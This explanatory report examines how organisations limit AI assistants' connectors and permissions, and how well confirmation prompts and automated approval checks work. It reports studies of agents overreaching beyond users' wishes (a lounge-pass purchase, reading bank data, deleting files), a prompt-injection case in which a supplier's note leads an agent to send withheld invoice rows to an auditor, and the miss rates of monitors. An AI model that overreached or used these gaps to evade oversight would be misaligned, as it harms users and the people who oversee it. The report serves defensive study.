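probability of harm = probability that the model attempts it × probability that the attempt succeeds.

Training reduces the first factor but rarely brings it to zero. Removing a tool can bring the second to zero if the model has no other way to get the same result. If the clerk's assistant can save drafts but has no way to send them, it can't send Harlow a false promise, however much it knows about accounting.

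Stein argues that the model determines how likely an agent is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether the misbehaviour does direct harm. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* similarly separates the model from its instructions and guardrails, its tools, and the environment it runs in. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can also choose how independently an agent operates without changing its capabilities.

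Restricting an assistant's tools is practical for companies. An administrator can read a list of tools and remove some of them, but can't inspect a model and predict everything it will try to do. The restriction also remains when the maker replaces the model with a more capable one, so an assistant that couldn't send email before still won't be able to.

The argument depends on three assumptions, all of which can be challenged: that each tool has a limited and recognisable purpose, that harmless tools stay harmless when combined, and that harm comes from the tools and not from the text people read.

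### Browsers can stand in for missing tools

An administrator gains little by removing `send_message` if the assistant can also control a browser where the clerk is signed in to the mailbox. The assistant can open the mailbox, type a message and click "Send". Clicking "Send" is the same browser operation as clicking on a news article. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

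Stein makes the same point with two tools. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose and obvious risks, so an administrator can decide whether anyone needs it. A browser tool can download the files a job requires, but it can also download malicious software. A tool that runs code is broader still, because the model can use it to write a replacement for a tool the administrator removed. General-purpose tools account for half of the downloads in Stein's data, so this seriously limits the argument.

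Companies can limit what the general-purpose tool can reach. The browser could run in a separate profile that isn't signed in to anything, or open only approved websites. Stein suggests making permission depend on the context of each call, and requiring a person to authenticate before large transfers and other consequential actions. A bank that requires a second employee to approve payments above a certain amount will stop an unapproved transfer whether the request came from a connector, a browser or the clerk. But each restriction removes some of the flexibility that made the browser useful.

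The objection therefore strengthens the case for connectors over browser control. If a connector has four mailbox tools, an administrator has four things to decide about, whereas an assistant using a browser signed in to the same mailbox can do nearly everything the clerk could do there.

### Harmless tools can combine into a harmful sequence

An assistant may cause a payment without having a payment tool. Suppose the clerk's company pays its approved invoices automatically every Friday, using the bank details in its supplier records. The assistant can read email and update those records, but it can't pay anyone. Then this happens:

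1. The assistant reads an email that appears to come from Harlow and gives a new account number.
2. It updates Harlow's record with the new number.
3. On Friday, the accounting program pays invoice 2093 into the new account.

If a criminal sent the email, the money is probably lost. The assistant made one read call and one change to a record, and the clerk could have reversed that change before Friday. Anthropic's study classified calls one at a time, so it would probably have counted both as reversible. Its 0.8% figure may therefore understate how often agents contribute to irreversible results.

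Checking every combination of tools by hand is impractical. Ten typical servers have 110 tools, which make 5,995 pairs, before counting longer sequences. A company can instead write rules for groups of tools, such as one that stops an assistant from changing payment details in any session where it has read email from outside the company. This rule would also block legitimate updates from suppliers, so a clerk would have to make those by hand.

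Employees can also combine individually harmless permissions to cause harm, so companies already have another defence. Many don't let the same person change a supplier's bank details and approve payments to that supplier, and some require a phone call to the supplier before any change takes effect. These controls still work if the company counts an assistant and the employee it acts for as one person, but they fail if one employee's assistant changes the details and another's approves the payment without either employee checking.

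### Readers can carry out what the assistant can't

An assistant with no write tools can still affect what its users do. Stein accepts that an agent limited to reasoning tools could deceive its users, although it couldn't act on its own. Some harmful output, such as instructions for making a weapon, requires no tool call, so limiting an assistant's tools doesn't replace limiting what the model will explain.

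Readers may also defer to an assistant more than they realise. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, who each studied a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended continuing or ending a policy. The analysts had to make four decisions about method along the way, each with two defensible options. A coin flip, which the analysts didn't know about, determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

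The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But its preferences about method predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

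Both options were defensible, so the analysts who followed the agent weren't making mistakes. The trial therefore can't show whether they would have accepted a bad argument as readily. It also involved data analysis rather than email. Still, it weakens the idea that an assistant is safe as long as a person takes the final action. If the clerk's assistant recommends paying one supplier before another and the clerk agrees, the payment will be recorded as the clerk's decision.

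Expertise may offer some protection. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying experience of data science worked on the same task with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. The study is too small to show how large the benefit is, and the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial were experienced too.

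Careful reading also takes time that people may not have. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Anthropic uses agents far more than most employers, so the reading load in a typical office is probably still smaller. A company with less time to spare could have a second person make important decisions without seeing the assistant's advice, then compare the two answers. That would reveal some of the cases where people defer to the assistant, but would be too slow for routine invoices.

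## How organisations and users set what is allowed

Few companies can have a second person check every routine invoice, so they decide in advance what an assistant may do on its own. ChatGPT and Claude divide this into four decisions:

1. Is the connector available in the organisation?
2. Who may use it?
3. Which of its actions are on?
4. When must the assistant ask first?

An assistant can take an action only if the user's rights, the connector's scopes and the workspace settings all allow it. Requiring the assistant to ask for approval only adds a pause before an allowed action. If a company wants no email to leave through an assistant, its administrator has to turn off the sending action. If the administrator only makes the assistant ask first, any employee can still approve the email.

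OpenAI has used similar names for two different settings, which makes them easy to confuse. In its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), published in June, "app permission controls" determine which actions are available, while in its December help pages, "app permissions" determine when ChatGPT asks for approval. An administrator who learned the terms from the June document could choose the strictest permission in December and wrongly believe that write actions were off.

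### ChatGPT's settings in December 2026

OpenAI now calls connectors "apps". In a Business workspace, they are on by default. OpenAI says new Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with selected apps on, and other new apps generally stay off until an administrator enables them. In July, all apps in Enterprise and Edu workspaces were off by default.

Administrators on Enterprise and Edu plans can limit an app to certain roles, such as the finance team. Administrators on Business plans can only turn an app on or off for everyone.

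The administrator then chooses the app's actions, either one at a time or by enabling all read actions or all write actions. The administrator also chooses whether ChatGPT enables all actions that the app gains later, only the read actions, or none. This choice doesn't affect existing actions, so "Disable new actions" won't turn off a sending action that is already on. In June, choosing both the read and write groups also selected automatic approval of future actions, so an administrator could approve write actions that didn't exist yet. Some apps have no action settings, so the administrator has to accept or reject the whole app.

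Four permission levels determine when ChatGPT asks. OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, a help page from July 2026 with a Malay title and a mostly English text, has different names for what appear to be the same levels:

| Name in December 2026 | Name in July 2026 | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Always ask | Asks before reading or changing anything |
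| Allow read actions | Any changes | Reads without asking, but asks before making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Important actions | Approves low-risk actions itself, and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them |
| Allow all actions | Never ask | Acts without further confirmation requests |

Administrators can sometimes choose "Allow all actions" for a single app, but the standard menu for a whole workspace doesn't include it. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, people with personal accounts may see an "Always allow" button when ChatGPT asks for approval. Members of a company's workspace don't get this lasting option, so they can't give ChatGPT standing permission for everything an app can do.

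The four levels apply to ordinary conversations. For Workspace Agents, which one person builds and others use, the builder decides which actions are available and when the agent asks for approval, within the workspace's policies. A company that chooses "Always ask" for conversations therefore has to check its agents separately. ChatGPT can start a task when a new email arrives. If an action in that task needs approval, the task pauses, so a reply to a supplier who writes on Friday night could wait until Monday.

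OpenAI's June document said that ChatGPT requires confirmation before any external write action. It also described a setting under which ChatGPT asks only before important or sensitive actions, which is closer to how the December levels work. Companies that based their policies on the first statement may be relying on a confirmation that their settings don't require.

### Claude's settings and how they combine

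On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must add a connector from the directory for the organisation before anyone can use it. Each member then normally signs in to the service. In its training for administrators, Anthropic calls these steps the organisation gate and the member gate, with a role gate between them. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes how administrators can remove the member's step for some connectors by authorising them once through the company's sign-in system. This saves work, but employees no longer decide whether to connect their accounts.

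Claude combines the third and fourth decisions in one setting. An owner sets each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". On Enterprise plans, an employee can also have one or more custom roles, each with its own setting for the tool. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* explains how these combine. If Blocked is 0, Needs approval is 1 and Always allow is 2, the rule is

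highest level available = min(organisation's setting, max(settings of the employee's roles)).

An employee with several roles gets the setting of the most permissive one, up to the limit set by the organisation. If the organisation's setting is 2 and the employee's roles are set to 0 and 1, the result is min(2, 1) = 1, so the tool needs approval. Employees can choose a stricter setting for themselves but not a looser one.

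Because the most permissive role applies, adding a stricter role doesn't restrict a user. For example, if a company gives contractors a "No sending" role but their standard role allows sending, they can still send. To stop them, the administrator has to remove or edit their standard role, or lower the setting for the whole organisation. Owners can also get misleading results when they test restrictions, because custom roles don't apply to them and they may be able to use tools that their employees can't.

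In Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Gmail's reading tools are on "Always allow" by default and its write tools on "Needs approval". Claude would therefore search a mailbox without asking, but ask before it sent anything. That description predates a change in how new sessions start. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes:

- In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action.
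- In Auto mode, an automated check reviews each action, and Claude asks only when needed.
- In Skip mode, Claude doesn't ask and nothing checks its actions.

In late October 2026, Anthropic began making Auto the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many individuals and small companies use these plans. In Auto mode, Claude can send an email without asking unless a check flags it as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic still describes asking before sending as the default, but only "outside Auto mode".

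Most new Enterprise sessions still started in Manual mode in November. Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, also requires members on Team and Enterprise plans to approve write tools for each task unless an owner turns this requirement off, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Tools labelled read-only are exempt, but most custom connectors have no labels, so members have to approve their read tools too. A write tool wrongly labelled read-only would presumably be exempt.

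The two companies' settings compare as follows:

| Decision | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Is the connector available? | Business: on by default. Enterprise and Edu: a selected set is on in new workspaces | Team and Enterprise: off until an owner adds it |
| Who may use it? | Enterprise and Edu: chosen roles. Business: everyone in the workspace | Enterprise: chosen roles. Team: everyone in the organisation |
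| Which actions are on? | Read and write actions, as groups or one by one, where the app allows it | Every tool that isn't set to "Blocked" |
| When must the assistant ask? | Depends on one of four levels | Depends on the tool's setting and the session's mode |

Connectors in Google's Gemini Enterprise also need approval from both the organisation and the user. Stanford University's *Available Connectors for AI Services* describes how the university approves connectors for Gemini and each user then clicks "Authorize" beside the ones they want. Microsoft 365 Copilot can access a customer's own email and files without a separate connector. Companies can limit that access by choosing who gets a licence and which content Copilot may process.

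None of the four decisions covers who sees the result. A beta feature also lets Claude answer requests in a company's Slack channels. If a member's request needs their own mailbox or calendar, Claude asks that member before using it, but everyone in the channel can read the answer. Anthropic says an automated check holds back answers that look sensitive but doesn't consider whether the other people in the channel have the same access. Owners can't turn the feature off for the whole organisation. On Enterprise plans, an administrator can require members to review every answer before Claude posts it.

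### One email through every layer

Suppose the accounts clerk's company has Claude's Enterprise plan and uses Gmail. The clerk asks Claude to tell Harlow that the company will pay on Friday. The email passes through these layers:

1. **Availability.** An owner has added the Gmail connector to the organisation. Otherwise the clerk couldn't use it.
2. **Sign-in.** The clerk has connected a Gmail account and accepted scopes that cover sending.
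3. **Roles.** The clerk has two roles. The one for all staff blocks the sending tool, and the one for the finance team sets it to "Needs approval". The finance role is more permissive, so it counts.
4. **Organisation.** The owner has set the tool to "Always allow" for the organisation. The finance role is stricter, so the tool still needs approval.
5. **Member.** The clerk's own menu offers only "Ask" and "Never", and the clerk has chosen "Ask".
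6. **Mode.** The session is in Auto mode, but Claude asks anyway because the company requires approval.
7. **Confirmation.** The clerk reads the email and approves it.
8. **Source system.** Google checks the access token and sends the email.

An administrator might change the finance role to "Always allow" because a colleague complained about interruptions. The change applies to everyone in the finance group and takes effect within 15 minutes. The clerk can then choose the same setting, after which the email will go out without a confirmation request.

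Claude shows the same message whether a role or the organisation's setting blocks a tool, so an employee can't tell which is responsible. They would have to ask an administrator to compare the two.

If an organisation requires confirmation for a connector's tool, that requirement also applies in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. No mode approves the tool's use automatically, not even the one that skips almost all other confirmation requests.

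### What "low-risk" leaves open

ChatGPT's third level lets it approve low-risk actions automatically. OpenAI's guide to app permissions lists actions that may need more review, including sending an email, creating or editing a file, changing who has access to something, and making a purchase. The list also covers any other action that can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo.

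Read literally, that covers almost every write action, since even saving a draft changes something in another service. Some write actions must still count as low-risk, because otherwise "Allow low-risk actions" would be the same as "Allow read actions". OpenAI's guide doesn't list them, so the clerk can't tell from it whether ChatGPT would ask before accepting a meeting invitation or adding a label to an email.

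The guide also doesn't explain whether a fixed list, the connector's own labels or a model makes the decision. A fixed list would be predictable, but would treat an email to a colleague like an email to a competitor. Labels come from the connector's author and are often missing or wrong. A model could consider the recipient, the content and the clerk's request, but its decisions would be hard to predict and might change with small differences in wording.

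None of the three methods can account for another program's automatic reaction, such as the farewell email sent to a customer marked "cancelled", unless someone supplies information about that reaction.

Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by setting rules for particular actions or arguments. OpenAI requires separate confirmation for every financial transaction through a ChatGPT plugin, whatever permissions the user has saved. OpenAI's June document also described Parameter Constraints, which let Enterprise administrators limit the values a tool accepts. For example, administrators could restrict an email tool to addresses in approved domains, or a search tool to messages from approved senders.

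A rule limiting who an assistant can send things to doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the risk. It would stop the assistant from forwarding Harlow's contract to a stranger, even if the clerk approved the request by mistake. But someone would have to keep the list of suppliers' domains up to date, and the rule wouldn't stop the assistant from making a false promise to Harlow itself.

### Approval by a second model

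Claude's Auto mode uses a second model to decide whether an action may go ahead. The model compares the proposed action with what the user asked for and with a set of rules about dangerous actions. If it blocks the action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often this check was wrong in an early version:

| What Anthropic tested | Number of actions | Error |
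|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by its own employees' coding agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% is 9 of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected only dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work and that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the sample is small and leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If the check misses the same subtle cases that people miss, the real rate is higher.

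In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. This kind of error could easily occur in office work. If the clerk writes "Sort out the Harlow invoice", she hasn't said whether Claude may look up the invoice, promise a payment date or dispute the amount.

Even if a check wrongly blocks few actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are overreach. At Anthropic's error rates, the check would block about 40 ordinary actions, catch about 8 cases of overreach and miss about 2. Roughly five out of six blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes do little harm if Claude finds another route, but a user who sees many of them may be tempted to turn the check off.

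Anthropic published newer results in August 2026. In a study with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Clearly dangerous commands are easier to judge than actions the user may or may not have wanted, so the 89% doesn't show that the check has become better at recognising overreach. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with artificial cases. Anthropic then strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

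Anthropic also examined real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the Auto sessions and 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval. This comparison is less conclusive than the controlled study, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

All these results come from Claude Code. Programmers can usually undo a change to a file in their own project, and the check can treat the project as safe. A mailbox has no such boundary, because its main purpose is to communicate with other people. Anthropic hasn't published equivalent error rates for email or calendar connectors, although Auto mode now covers them.

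Anthropic thinks the check substantially improves safety for people who had turned off confirmation requests, but arguably reduces it for those who had carefully reviewed every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What two universities allow

Stanford University and the University of Texas at Austin publish lists of the connectors they allow. Stanford's list has 41 entries, including web search. The university offers 36 of them in Claude, 30 in ChatGPT and 12 in Gemini Enterprise. Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook, SharePoint and Slack are available in all three.

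Several teams at Stanford review each connector for privacy, security and technical feasibility. People who want another connector must submit its web address and explain what they would use it for. Some approvals come with conditions that depend on the user. For example, researchers mustn't put restricted or unpublished research data into queries to certain research connectors, because the vendor may record the queries.

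Stanford's School of Medicine disables the Zoom, Microsoft 365 and Google connectors in Claude for its members, whatever data they handle, and makes no exceptions. In ChatGPT, it disables only the Zoom connector. The difference probably reflects Stanford's decision to approve ChatGPT, but not Claude, for protected health information, though that doesn't explain why Zoom is disabled in both.

The University of Texas at Austin allows far fewer connectors. Its *Apps and Connectors* lists ten for ChatGPT and six for Claude as of June 15, 2026. ChatGPT users can connect Outlook, SharePoint, Teams, Slack and GitHub, among others. Claude users can connect Microsoft 365, the design programs Canva and Figma, and a few project management programs. Neither list includes Gmail or Google Drive.

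The university's team can enable only connectors covered by an active university contract, for security, privacy and procurement reasons. This rule is easy to apply and gives the university a supplier it can hold to agreed terms. However, a safe and useful connector may be missing because nobody has signed a contract for it.

Both universities' reasons have more to do with where data goes and who is responsible for it than with what the assistant may do there. Neither list shows which individual actions are on or when the assistant must ask. UT Austin's short descriptions hint at which actions are on. ChatGPT can "search and reference" Outlook email, but it can send messages in Slack. The university also asks users to review confirmation requests carefully before they allow an assistant to send, edit, delete or share anything, so it relies partly on its users for the fourth decision.

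Anthropic's training for administrators recommends starting with read access and adding write access when a group has shown a need for it. A person responsible for data risks should approve each addition. In its example of an imaginary company, everyone can read the shared drive and the internal wiki, but only engineers can create and change work tickets. The order matters because employees build routines around what an assistant can do, and removing write access later breaks them.

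### Connectors that nobody approved

These settings apply only to connectors and accounts that the organisation manages. Employees can add a connector to a personal account, install one on their own computer or sign up for a new AI product with a work email address. The Vercel employee signed up for Context.ai's office suite this way and gave it access to a work account.

There are no good measurements of how many employees connect office programs to AI assistants without approval. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, collect the nearest available figures, most of them from surveys and security vendors:

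| Finding | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|
| 50.8% of developers in nearly 10,000 developer environments had installed at least one MCP server | How many lacked approval, and how many reached office data |
| 78% of people who used AI at work in 2024 brought their own AI tools | Whether they connected the tools to anything |
| 44% of employees in a 2025 global study admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy | Whether a connector was involved |

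The first figure comes closest to measuring connectors, but it covers developers, who install far more software than most office workers, and it includes servers that their employers had approved. The vendor that collected it found some servers missing from companies' central inventories, but Canale and Soulis don't give a percentage. The other two figures suggest that many employees would connect an unapproved tool if it helped them, but they don't show how many have done so.

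Canale and Soulis built software that looks for AI agents on Windows computers. It checks installed programs, settings files and connections to AI companies' servers, and notifies the user when it finds an agent. In tests with 12 artificial agents on one computer, it detected every agent in most runs. An agent that was active only occasionally appeared in about one scan in three, so hourly scans would often take several hours to find it.

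Such software can miss custom connectors in Claude. Anthropic's servers connect to the outside program, so the employee's computer may show only ordinary use of Claude. The employer is more likely to find the connection in the source system, where Google or Microsoft records which outside programs have access.

Companies can also block some connections in advance. Anthropic's Enterprise customers can stop accounts on their email domain from connecting to Claude outside the organisation. OpenAI offers something similar for 29 apps, but Enterprise customers have to ask its support staff to turn it on. It also doesn't affect existing connections, so a work mailbox already connected to a personal ChatGPT account stays connected until someone removes it.

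Connectors that run on an employee's own computer are harder to control. Claude's role settings don't apply to them, so the company has to manage the computer itself, for example by restricting which programs employees can install.

Blocking may also push employees towards tools that are harder to detect. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition left a company with nearly as much risk as doing little. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it supports giving employees an easy way to ask for what they need. In Claude, members can request a connector from its directory page. Anthropic turns this feature on by default for Team plans, but on Enterprise plans an owner has to turn it on.

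## How people respond when asked to confirm

A company that sets a tool to "Needs approval" relies on users to refuse bad requests. People approve nearly every request, which isn't necessarily careless, since most are probably harmless. But when experimenters planted harmful or unwanted actions among the requests, people approved between 24% and 86% of them, depending on the task and what the screen showed.

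### Field data from a coding agent

Most of the field data come from Claude Code. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, then gave a newer figure of 97% in August.

Many users also turned off some or all confirmation requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without confirmation. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

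People rely less on confirmation requests as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, during about 9% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does before it next stops), compared with about 5% for new users.

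Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the tool, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. The figures fit that explanation and others. Experienced users probably set harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrusted the tool may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Because the tool asked for approval by default, part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting that turns the requests off.

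### Why email may be different

Programmers can usually undo an agent's changes and test them by running the code, but the accounts clerk can't test an email to Harlow by sending it. Anthropic warns that the shift towards watching may be slower or take a different form in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

In other ways, the clerk may have an easier job than the programmer. A coding request can show a long command that even a programmer struggles to read, whereas an email is in plain language and names its recipient. The clerk also sees fewer requests, since the Harlow task needs only one if the assistant can read messages and save drafts without asking. Anthropic describes programmers making dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. But an email that is easy to read can still be hard to check. A clerk who reads "We will pay invoice 2093 on Friday" can't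 tell from the text that the company has already paid it.

People who connect a mailbox may also differ from the people behind the coding figures. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Many of the people behind the coding figures might therefore refuse to connect a mailbox, and those who do connect one may be more trusting than average.

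### What a 93% acceptance rate can hide

Let b be the share of requests that are unsafe, L the share of safe requests that people approve, and U the share of unsafe requests that people approve. Then

acceptance rate = (1 − b)L + bU.

Very different reviewers can produce the same result:

| Reviewer | Unsafe requests (b) | Safe ones approved (L) | Unsafe ones approved (U) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
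| Perfect | 7% | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Inattentive | 7% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Careful but fussy | 0.1% | 93.1% | 0% | 93% |

The perfect reviewer and the fussy reviewer both stop every unsafe request, while the inattentive reviewer lets nearly all of them through. But most of the requests the fussy reviewer refuses are safe. The reviewer may refuse them because the agent chose the wrong file or a clumsy way to do the job.

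The rarer unsafe requests are, the less you can learn from the acceptance rate about how people handle them. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, someone who approves every unsafe request has an acceptance rate just 0.1 percentage points higher than someone who refuses them all. Ordinary differences between projects would easily hide that gap. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't prove that users became less careful, because Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions. To measure how people handle unsafe requests, researchers have to know which requests are unsafe, and the simplest way is to plant them.

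### A dangerous command among routine ones

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86.4% of the time. They worked in a coding environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed the dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request because they have already approved so many, would produce this pattern. But testers who hurried may also have been more likely to reach their 50th request, which could explain some of the drop.

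If users refused only unsafe requests, 22% of all requests would have to be unsafe for the 86.4% to be consistent with the 97% acceptance rate. That seems far too high. Real users are probably more careful with their own projects than the testers were with someone else's, or they refuse many requests for reasons other than safety.

The automated check in Claude's Auto mode blocked 937 of the study's commands, including 800 that a tester approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the check let through, so adding their refusals would have raised the number blocked to just 943. Another 110 commands got past both the testers and the check.

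Anthropic published these results when it made Auto mode the default, so it had an interest in results that favoured the check. The testers also had nothing to lose. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, nonetheless accepted the main finding about people and called confirmation fatigue real. He objected that the check still misses 11% of the commands.

### An acceptable step that completes a forbidden sequence

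Some confirmation requests look harmless even to someone who reads every word. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor.

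The user has permitted sending, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Only from the file's history could the user tell that it contains the details they wanted to withhold. A confirmation request that shows only the final step gives them almost no chance of noticing.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each volunteer used one type of screen, so the study collected 960 decisions in all:

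| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

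Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained identical facts, but the linked version added a sentence explaining what the action would do in light of the earlier steps. In the auditor example, the volunteer read there that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and had to decide whether this broke the user's instructions.

The linked version may not be better than the plain log. Its rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower after adjustment for differences such as the type of task, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. It also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

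Better evidence also has drawbacks. Suppose that 1% of an office's requests are unsafe and that people there behave like the volunteers. Over 10,000 requests, replacing the short description with linked evidence would stop about 31 more unsafe actions, but people would also refuse about 580 more legitimate requests and spend roughly 47 more hours reviewing. That might be worthwhile for payments but not for calendar entries. The 580 is rough because it comes from a difference of only 7 approvals in 120.

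The benefit in real use could also be smaller than in the study. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to look closely. An office worker who sees 99 harmless requests for each unsafe one may stop reading the evidence. The volunteers also saw only accurate statements about the earlier steps. In a separate test, the software that tracks those steps detected 89% of violations, so in practice some unsafe requests would come with no sign of the problem.

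### Rules that lead back to a request

People can also set limits before the assistant starts work, when nothing is interrupting them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day, which included emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening.

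The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan compared three ways of controlling them:

- One group approved or refused every action.
- A second group had help from a model, which let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant. Those 10 included all seven cases of overreach.
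- A third group wrote rules in advance. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
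| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After correction for multiple comparisons, its difference from approving every action remained statistically significant, but its difference from automated review did not.

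Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant tried to act. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although a "never" rule would have blocked two cases of overreach without blocking any necessary action.

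It's less clear why these participants approved more overreach than the other groups when the assistant asked. Part of the gap may exist because people who disliked an action had already covered it with a "never" rule, leaving the more willing ones to answer requests. But that can't explain the whole gap, because counting every participant and every rule, 60% of the overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already taken precautions, though the experiment didn't test this. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

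Yan assigned most participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Among participants recruited before then, the gap between rules and case-by-case approval was larger, at 25 percentage points, but only 16 of them wrote rules.

Overreach isn't always harmful. The action participants approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, approval rates were 32% in the first group, 40% in the second and 61% in the third. Participants might have been stricter if their own money or messages had been at risk.

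The second group's results bear on any automated check that refers risky actions to a person. If the check misses a share m of unwanted actions and a person approves a share U of the rest, then

share that goes ahead = m + (1 − m)U.

In Yan's experiment, the model referred every case of overreach to the participants, but they approved 46% of them, so the check stopped only the other 54%. A system that blocks flagged actions without asking the user avoids this problem, but it will also block some actions the user wanted.

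### What approval fatigue looks like at work

Salerno and colleagues conducted a survey and 18 interviews. Of the survey respondents who answered questions about confirmation requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true figure may be higher because people tend not to notice or admit this.

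Attention also depends on the request. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, so their U may be lower for the most dangerous actions than for unsafe actions in general. But Anthropic's testers mostly approved a clearly dangerous command, so people who intend to check such requests carefully may stop doing so during a long session.

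Time pressure makes this worse. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read none of what the agent wrote, only testing whether it ran. A clerk with 60 supplier emails to answer before lunch would be similarly tempted to skip the reading, but would have no test to run afterwards.

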